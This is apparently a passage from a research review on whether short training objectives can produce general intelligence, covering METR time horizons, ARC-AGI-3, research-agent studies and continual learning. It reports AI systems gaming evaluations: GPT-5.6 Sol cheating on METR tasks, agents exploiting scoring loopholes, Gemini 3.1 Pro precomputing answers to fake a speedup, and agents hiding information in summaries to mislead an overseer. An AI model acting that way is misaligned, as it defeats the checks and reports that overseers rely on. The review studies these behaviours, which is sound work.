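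The approval must not depend on the real outcome. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used its result as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because summaries that misled the fixed copy earned higher scores. This rules out letting the overseer see what happens, the most obvious way to give it accurate foresight.

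MONA therefore limits performance, because an agent will not learn any plan that its overseer fails to understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to expert players. An overseer with their knowledge would have given it a low score. The researchers argue that MONA could still produce superhuman performance, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised, but they do not recommend MONA for current systems.

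These experiments show that training on a one-step objective can produce an agent that acts usefully over several steps, but they offer little support for the idea that such training can produce foresight by itself. In the grid, the approval scores already contained a solution to the whole task. In the programming task, the overseer's scores did not account for coverage, so the agent's better tests presumably came partly from what Gemini had learned before the experiment. Both language-model tasks also had only two steps. Carlsmith's imagined company likewise had to get its foresight from an evaluator.

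## How current systems perform on long and unfamiliar tasks

If training on short episodes limits what a model can do, the model should do worse on tasks that are longer than those episodes or unlike them. Most commercial developers don't disclose how long their training episodes are, so outsiders can't tell which tests exceed that length. The evidence is therefore indirect, because outsiders can only measure how success changes as tasks get longer and less familiar.

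### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its original paper from 2025, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times. According to a technical note from METR (2026), the analysts fit this curve to the results:

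P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 71 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

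The time horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, not how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

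| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
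| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The first five rows come from METR's January update (METR, 2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In the January data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024.

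Horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter, and for Opus 4.6 the horizon was only a little over an hour. A model can therefore do a day's work on some attempts and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised for an afternoon.

### Where the measurements stop being reliable

METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

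Because there are so few long tasks, small choices can greatly change the measured horizon. Excluding tasks whose text is public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks.

The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the recalculation assumed strictly better performance. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

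The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to measure because the model sometimes cheated. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating attempts are left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

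### What longer horizons say about short episodes

The horizon rose about two-hundredfold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, with no sign of a barrier at any length. Models may have learned skills from short training episodes that carry over to longer tasks, or developers may have lengthened the episodes. Determining which happened from the horizons would also require details of how the models were trained.

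How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the length of an agent's episode. An agent that writes a program in one go may need far fewer steps than a person who writes and tests it piece by piece, so a task that takes a person 12 hours could fit inside a one-hour training episode. METR also fits a smooth curve to its results, so the curve would show a gradual decline even if a model's success collapsed just beyond the length of its training episodes.

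METR's tasks also resemble training episodes in that each is self-contained, has a clear goal and ends with an automatic score. Doing well on them is good evidence that a model can sustain long work of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can do jobs in which the goal is vague, other people are involved or the result takes months to appear. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Real work and harder judgements

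OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own researchers' work. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, a model with a 16-hour horizon and the same β as in the example above should complete about 64% of six-hour tasks.

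Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human testers who, like new hires, don't know the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher four hours might take one of these testers much longer. Success also varies with the kind of work, and OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

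METR has also begun to test judgement. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a public AI research contest and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

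This pattern fits how developers train models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic check, and nobody has one for whether an evaluation is useful or a philosophical argument is sound. But the pattern doesn't prove that the training method is the cause, since these tasks may be harder for any learner.

Current systems also score low on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on November 2, 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and gives agents up to eight hours per task. In finance, for example, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law.

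Safety filters explain some of the failures. SemiAnalysis says the filters hurt the performance of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra rises to first place when the three fields where the filters intervened are excluded. The filters probably don't explain the zeros in law, which was not one of those fields.

### ARC-AGI-3: puzzles without instructions

GDPx tasks are long, but they cover law and finance, which people have written a great deal about. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing purely unfamiliar tasks. It consists of interactive puzzles, like small video games, without instructions. The agent has to work out by trial and error what its actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so an agent that wastes many actions scores lower than one that learns as quickly as a person.

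DeepMind's AdA faced a similar challenge in XLand, but it had trained on vast numbers of tasks from the same simulated world. On ARC-AGI-3, a language model has to rely on whatever general skill at exploring it gained in training. Anything it learns about a puzzle during the test is in-context learning.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this was on the "Standard harness", which is the same for every developer. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history it sees. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the "Provider Adapter", which used OpenAI's own methods for managing that history. It beat the human standard for efficiency on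 96% of levels and, on average, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people.

In six months, leading models went from almost complete failure to a high score under the same conditions. This is strong evidence against the view that systems trained on text and scored episodes can only repeat what they have practised. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar puzzles, which developers can build in large numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation also cautions that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. Its puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike most situations people face.

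### Whether scaffolding counts for or against the objective

The model was the same for both of Astra's scores, so the 37-point difference came from software. One reading is that the training objectives had already produced the ability to solve nearly all the puzzles, and the Standard harness hid it. The 99.9% would then be the better measure of what training achieved, just as a person who solves a long problem with a notebook still gets credit for solving it.

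The opposite reading is that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence, so if engineers have to build that part by hand, the training objectives have not produced it. This objection is weaker if the harness only lets the model write notes and read them later, because the model still decides what is important. But if the harness contains rules specific to these puzzles, the engineers have done some of the problem-solving.

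The need for scaffolding is a minor objection to the claim that the objectives suffice in practice, because the software costs little and works with many tasks. It is a more serious objection to the claim that the objectives suffice on their own, but the division between model and scaffold is not fixed. Developers can train a model to use its own notes and summaries, so that reward also shapes how it manages its memory.

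An experiment on long research tasks suggests that a model's harness often affects its reliability more than the best result it can reach. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three models in different harnesses on the same 36 tasks. When they counted only the best of three attempts, each model's average score changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over all attempts varied more, rising by 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code when the researchers switched to the developer's own harness.

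Another model also improved a scaffold automatically, using three tasks that involved making a computer system faster. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, with no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. Scaffolds can therefore be specialised in the same way as trained models, and a high score with a custom scaffold may be weak evidence of how well a system would do other work.

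### Agents that do AI research

Research is a demanding test because it is long and its results should be new. Li and colleagues tested a limited form of it with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in June and July 2026. In each of the 36 tasks, an agent received a working but deliberately poor program or model and had two to 12 hours to improve it. An automatic checker scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting point and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for 756 runs in total. The full evaluation, which also included the harness experiments, cost about $100,000 in model use.

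Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 in average score, but only 0.122 when each model was scored on its best attempt. The weaker models could often find good solutions, but less consistently.

To locate the failures, Li and colleagues scored three parts of the work separately:

- Framing: how soon the agent found a promising direction, and how good its best result was.
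- Execution: whether the changes it made ran and gave correct results.
- Feedback: whether it kept its best result and recovered when a change made things worse.

All seven models scored well on execution, from 0.880 to 0.967, but much lower on framing, from 0.473 to 0.612. Feedback scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.928, though some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920 mainly because it seldom made things worse. It submitted fewer than three versions per run on average, so it had few setbacks to recover from.

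The agents' weak point also depended on the task. When speeding up code for graphics processors, they struggled to find a good approach but rarely lost one they had found. Their code nearly always ran when they were developing machine learning models, but they had trouble keeping the gains they made.

Few of the solutions were original. Li and colleagues took the best of each model's three attempts at each task, which gave them 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these by type, and the researchers reviewed each one it had labelled as novel and confirmed only three. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques, and 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring. The researchers conclude that current agents are more like engineering optimizers than autonomous researchers.

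The count of three may be too low, because the researchers manually checked only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had flagged. There is also no human count to compare it with. Experts given 12 hours to speed up a program would probably also use established techniques, since those usually work. The checker rewarded better scores rather than new ideas, and Li and colleagues point out that optimizing harder for the same reward could lead to more exploitation of loopholes instead of better research.

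### What agents keep from earlier work

A person who works on a problem for months uses what they learned in the first week. Li and colleagues tested whether agents also use what they learned earlier, both within a task and from one task to the next.

For the first test, the researchers stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it with two copies of the agent. One copy kept its memory and notes, while the other received the same half-finished solution with the conversation, notes and code comments erased. They then compared the next version each copy saved. Six of the seven models did better with their experience, by between 0.036 and 0.145 points. The exception, Kimi-K2.7-Code, did slightly worse on average because it sometimes submitted incomplete work, though experience helped it on more tasks than it harmed. The agents had learned something useful during the run that was not visible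 in the solution.

The second test is closer to keeping knowledge from one session to the next. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from a task it had finished, then attempted other tasks of the same general kind with only that file to help it. Each model attempted each of these 19 tasks three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most: its average score rose by 0.093. GPT-5.5 gained 0.063, Opus 4.7 hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.017.

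DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons were about habits, such as checking the constraints and returning to an earlier version after a failure. It scored zero in 13 of 57 attempts without these lessons and in none with them. Other lessons were too specific. Opus 4.7 had learned to speed up a program by storing results for reuse, and spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was different. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to cheat by computing an answer during the warm-up and returning it during the timed test, which raised its score without making the program faster.

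The models also made better use of short lists of lessons than of full access to the files from the earlier task. Lessons written by a stronger model helped that model but not a weaker one, LongCat-2.0.

This was only a single step from one task to another. LifelongAgentBench (2025) and SEA-Eval (2026), both cited by Li and colleagues, instead give agents a sequence of tasks and measure how their experience accumulates. A lessons file is also limited, because it holds only what the model can put into words. Proposals for learning during use try to go further by changing the system itself.

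### Separating the objective from everything else

Tests of finished systems measure their abilities but don't identify which part of development produced them. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, developers changed the training text, the computing power, the amount and variety of reinforcement learning, and the scaffolds, so the two-hundredfold rise in horizons reflects all of these changes. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 isolate the effect of the harness because the same model was run in two harnesses, but none of these tests isolates the effect of the training objective.

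To test whether episode length matters, a developer could train two copies of one pretrained model on the same kinds of work with the same computing power, limiting one copy's episodes to ten minutes and allowing the other ten hours. If both did equally well on tasks that take several days, episode length would matter little. If only the second copy succeeded, longer episodes would be the likely reason. The controlled experiments on episode length used far smaller systems and simpler tasks, so we can't predict the result from them.

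Failures are just as hard to interpret. The zeros on GDPx's law tasks might mean that short objectives cannot produce legal judgement, that the models had practised too few legal tasks, or that the marking was very strict. A high score next year would be ambiguous too. The 14 start-ups that wrote the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so by then the models may have trained on many similar tasks.

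## The argument that general intelligence requires learning after training

A language model's weights normally stay the same after its release. Several prominent researchers argue that a system like this cannot be generally intelligent. They often also argue that a system trained to imitate people cannot tell which of its own ideas are good. A system can have either defect without the other. AlphaZero judges chess moves very well but learns nothing after training. A language model that kept training on each day's news would keep learning but might still fail to recognise a good new idea.

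### Whether an imitator can judge its own ideas

In June 2026, Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning researcher and textbook author, criticized AI's reliance on imitation. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. Sutton argues that generative models produce plenty of variations but cannot evaluate them, so good new ideas are lost. He allows that the evaluation can come from elsewhere, such as a user picking the best of several images, a checkmate, a valid proof, or a successful run of a program.

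This limits the argument to pure prediction. Sutton credits AlphaZero, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code with "true creativity and true discovery". AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Games, proofs and programming tasks all end with a result that can be checked, which an episodic objective needs. Sutton's list also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and learned mostly from shapes that laboratories had already determined. That is closer to prediction than to trial and error, so his distinction between the two is not entirely consistent.

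David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, imagines releasing a language model in a society that believes the earth is flat. In the *Wired* interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says that without any way to interact with the world, the model would go on believing this, even if it kept improving its own code.

The example depends more on the model's isolation than on its training objective. People in that society might have written about ships whose hulls vanish before their masts, or about the round shadow on the moon during an eclipse, and a model could in principle infer from those reports that the Earth is round. It couldn't check by making its own observations, but a person locked in a library couldn't either. A model that can run experiments, and is rewarded when its predictions come true, can avoid the problem Silver describes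 even if every experiment is a separate episode.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended next-token prediction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict people's words well enough, a model must understand the thoughts, feelings and circumstances behind them. A user could then ask the model what someone of great insight, wisdom and ability would do. Even if the training data contained no such person, the model could extrapolate from ordinary people. Sutskever expected this to work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

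Part of his claim is easy to justify. Suppose writers answer a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly across ten wrong answers. A perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of 70% and each wrong one 3%. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it is right every time, even though none of the writers it learned from were. This works only when people make different mistakes. If 90% of writers think the earth is flat, the most probable answer is that it is flat. To answer correctly, the model would have to predict how a wiser person's answer would differ from what nearly everyone writes. The next-token loss doesn't directly reward that, because it scores only text that people wrote. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence to explore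 approaches beyond large language models.

Another reply is that a training objective does not determine how the trained system thinks. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws an analogy with evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction, though someone doing arithmetic is thinking about neither. The essay adds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory inputs. It also describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. The model represents its position in the line on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare quantities, a method that nobody could have inferred from the loss function.

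So prediction might produce a system that can evaluate ideas, but to find out whether it does, we have to study trained models rather than the loss they were trained on. The essay does not show that these models evaluate ideas well. METR's staff found that current models, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning, were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The comparison with the brain also supports the view that general intelligence requires learning after training, because brains keep learning throughout life.

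### A world too big to learn in advance

The case for learning during use rests largely on the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that because such an agent cannot fit the world's workings into its weights, it must keep deciding what to remember and forget.

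Suppose a courier can remember 100 addresses in a city of 10,000, and each month works in a different district with 100 addresses. A courier whose memory never changes will know on average 1% of the addresses in each month's district, while one who learns each new district will soon know nearly all of them. The city has not changed, so continual learning can help even in a stable world if the learner's capacity is small enough. In *The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper on the hypothesis, agents with limited capacity likewise do best by continually adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution.

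Javed and Sutton argue that building a bigger agent would not solve the problem, because the world grows more complex as computing power increases. For example, a trading program on faster chips must compete with other programs that also run on faster chips. *The World Is Bigger!* goes further and treats the agent as part of its environment, so the agent is limited however much capacity it has.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical study of decision-makers with limited memory, finds that the performance lost to limited memory shrinks to zero if memory grows faster than the complexity of the world. If memory grows no faster than complexity, then under a further technical assumption, performance eventually gets worse even though the total memory is larger. For example, suppose the number of things to keep track of doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. If memory quadruples from 10,000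 units to 40,000, the learner has 20 units for each thing instead of 10. If memory only doubles, the learner still has 10.

Nobody has established which case applies to AI. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' (2024) platonic representation hypothesis, which is that different networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in good enough simulations should cope with the real world without further learning. The big world hypothesis is more plausible for details, such as which suppliers a firm currently trusts, than for general principles, such as how to negotiate with a supplier. It also leaves open how much a small agent loses by not knowing the details, since a courier with a street map, for example, may lose very little.

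### Streams of experience

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* turns these ideas into a research programme. It argues that human data is running out as a source of progress and that agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act. Each agent would have a single "stream" of experience lasting months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and activity through wearable devices and adjust its advice as long-term trends appeared. It could accept a short-term setback for a long-term gain.

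Silver and Sutton also want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert who scores a health plan in advance can reward only what they already understand. Rewards based on measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep or exam results could favor a plan that no expert would have chosen. To keep such an agent under its user's control, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines the measurements into one reward according to the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. In DeepMind's MONA experiments, by contrast, a farsighted overseer must decide whether to approve each action without seeing its outcome.

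The word "stream" covers two changes that a developer could make separately. One is to lengthen the training horizon, so that an action's results still count a year later, and the other is to keep the system learning during use. An agent could learn continually from separate ten-minute episodes, each with its own reward, and a system that stops learning after training could have trained on simulated year-long episodes. Evidence that agents need to keep learning therefore does not show that episodic objectives are inadequate, because only the longer horizon departs from an episodic objective.

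Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology is already a strong enough foundation, given suitable algorithms. They acknowledge that agents pursuing goals over long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

### How networks lose the ability to learn

The simplest way to build an agent that learns during use is to leave its training algorithm running. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks trained this way gradually lose the ability to learn. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old material as it learns new material.

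Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 kinds used gave about half a million possible pairs. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean that the network was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they performed about as well as a linear network, one of the simplest kinds of learner, and with some settings they did worse. The results were averaged over 30 runs.

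A second experiment measured the damage by comparing a network that kept learning with new networks trained from scratch. The first network learned to recognise five kinds of object from another image collection, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the old images always available. Its earlier learning helped at first, and it did better than a new network trained on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than a new network's.

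In one episodic reinforcement learning experiment, long training on a single unchanging task destroyed the ability to do it. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward efficiently in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback, performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. The researchers saw similar damage when they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps.

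Many of the networks' units (the simple elements that pass signals to one another) had stopped responding or had become too similar to be useful. In the robot's network, the weights also kept growing. A new network starts with small random weights, which give it varied units to build on, and ordinary training gradually reduces this variety.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues restored the variety with an algorithm called continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few of the least useful units. For each unit, the program keeps a running estimate of usefulness,

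u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h|(|w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_n|)

where h is the unit's current output and w_1 to w_n are the weights on its connections to the next layer. If a unit's output is 0.5 and it has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4, its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An earlier estimate of 0.1 would then rise to 0.102. A unit that stays silent, or that later units ignore, drifts towards zero.

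When the program replaces a unit, it gives the new one random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. The program then protects the new unit from replacement for a period, since it would otherwise look useless and be replaced immediately. Replacement is rare. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the program replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

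This alone eliminated the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. When the researchers also added a slight penalty on large weights, the walking robot kept improving throughout 50 million steps. The penalty alone worked well on the paired photographs but less well for the robot. Dohare and colleagues conclude that continued learning requires a random component as well as gradient descent.

That conclusion concerns the algorithm rather than the objective, because continual backpropagation lowers the same loss, or raises the same episodic reward, as ordinary training. If it solves the problem, it makes these objectives more useful.

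It is uncertain how far the results apply to large language models. Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study of these models would require too much computation, thousands of times as much as training one network. In a test with scrambled images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. The researchers also note that networks may not lose plasticity over a small number of tasks.

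In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The image experiments do not establish this, because in one the network kept receiving the old images, and in the other nobody tested it on earlier tasks.

### Learning without new weights

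One reply to the critics is that current systems already learn in context during use. Silver and Sutton agree in a footnote that adapting in context counts as learning from experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a near-perfect score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which is strong evidence that current systems can learn this way.

Those puzzles are much shorter than a job, however. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second gets through about 1.4 million in an eight-hour day and more than 500 million in a year. It must discard or summarise almost all of this, so it has to choose what to keep, as the big world hypothesis describes. Written notes work well for facts and explicit advice, and they would be enough for the courier. They are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle. In the experiment on research agents, written lessons from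 an earlier task helped some models but not others.

Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found Core Automation, thinks notes of this kind are not enough. According to The Decoder, he believes models will remain limited as long as they don't learn directly from data as they encounter it. Nobody has yet run the test that would settle the matter, in which a fixed model with good notes and a model that updates its weights do the same job for several months.

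### Retraining

A developer can also replace the model often. Dohare and colleagues say that developers usually discard the old network once enough new data has accumulated, then train a new one on all the data. Their experiment with 100 kinds of object supports this practice, because the new network ended up more accurate than the one that had been learning continuously.

Retraining on all the data is expensive. If each month brings new text equal to 1% of the original collection, a developer who retrains on everything every month will spend nearly 13 times as much in a year as the original training cost. Training only on the new text would cost about 0.12 times as much as the original training, or roughly a hundredth as much as retraining. But Dohare and colleagues warn that simply continuing to train seldom works well, since the new data tends to have either too much effect or too little.

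Retraining answers the objection for knowledge that everyone needs, such as a new programming language. It helps much less with what a copy of the model learns at one hospital, because the records are private and knowledge of the hospital's routines is useless elsewhere. Keeping a separate copy for every workplace would avoid both problems, but it would be practical only if updating each copy were cheap.

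### More training of the same kind

If someone found an efficient and reliable way to update a model's weights during use, the model might learn to predict the documents it had read that day, or earn reward for the tasks it had completed. On this view, learning after deployment is more next-token or episodic training. If general intelligence required it, that would count against the claim that these objectives suffice alone, but not against the claim that they suffice in practice. In SEAL, a 2025 method that already works partly this way, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it.

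Recent work goes further by having a model edit its own weights without any training algorithm. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen3.5 family access to their own weights, a set of graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming environment that blocked gradient descent. In each session, a model could run itself up to 20 times to examine its internal activity or compare edited and unedited versions. It could then submit an edit or withdraw.

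In one session, the model with 27 billion weights noticed that about 80% of its answers ran out of tokens before they were complete, although 96% of those it finished were right. It compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished with its activity on 20 that didn't, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, d, of length 1. It then edited two weight matrices in one of its early layers by the rule

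W ← W − 0.05dd^T W

A matrix that had been adding 2 units of activity along d would now add 1.9, and its effect in every other direction would stay the same. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was only narrowly statistically significant.

The researchers then ran sessions in which an outside program tested each proposed edit on held-out problems before the model made its decision. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit, which raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of one type, improved accuracy by 6.6 points. In the same family, the model with two billion weights made no edit, and those with four and nine billion broke themselves by adding random noise.

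The model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. The researchers replaced eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The intact model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. With that repair alone, the copy would have reached 55%, so the model's edits to other matrices lowered its accuracy.

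These experiments show that a language model can improve itself by editing its weights, but not that it can build up experience this way. Much of the gain came from more answers finishing before they ran out of tokens, so the model was making better use of mathematics it had already learned. Every session began with the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that the newsroom had found no independent replication by November 26. The article also describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, largely by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that seldom repeated itself.

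The way the model found its edits supports the view that learning during use needs no new kind of objective. The model proposed changes, tested them on separate problems with known answers, and kept those that worked, which are Sutton's three steps of discovery. It did this with abilities gained from pretraining and later training. But this does not meet Silver and Sutton's demand for a longer horizon, because a model that updates its weights after every task may still never learn from consequences that appear a year later.

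### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun shares Sutton's doubts about language models but recommends a different remedy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that the field should aim for systems that learn new tasks quickly. Such systems need strong prior assumptions about how the world works. The paper suggests acquiring these through self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts some parts of its data from others, and using world models to plan.

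An agent can try out several actions in its world model, compare the predicted results and carry out the action with the best one. If the goal changes, it can use the same predictions to make a different plan without practising the new task. Silver and Sutton also want agents to have world models, and to correct them throughout their stream of experience.

This argument is compatible with training networks to predict. Next-token training is itself a form of self-supervised learning, so the disagreement is largely about what a network should predict. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports LeCun's view that capable agents need world models, but it also means that a developer may produce an agent with a world model without deliberately building one. The theorem doesn't show which training method produces an accurate model most efficiently.

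Goldfeder and colleagues also reject general intelligence as a goal. They argue that people seem general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computer programs play far better. Evolution made people good at adapting within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. A system with finite resources that tried to learn every possible task could devote almost none of them to each, so specialists will outperform it.

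Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In Musk and Hassabis's view, a human brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

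That answer is fair, but it has little bearing on what short objectives can produce. General intelligence in the ordinary sense requires only about as much breadth as people have, and the tasks people care about share a lot of structure. Cheng and colleagues found that one model trained on six domains did about as well in each as the specialist models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system must give up much performance to gain breadth. The paper's emphasis on how fast a system adapts is more useful, and it gives critics of fixed systems something to measure.

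### Rival expectations and two new companies

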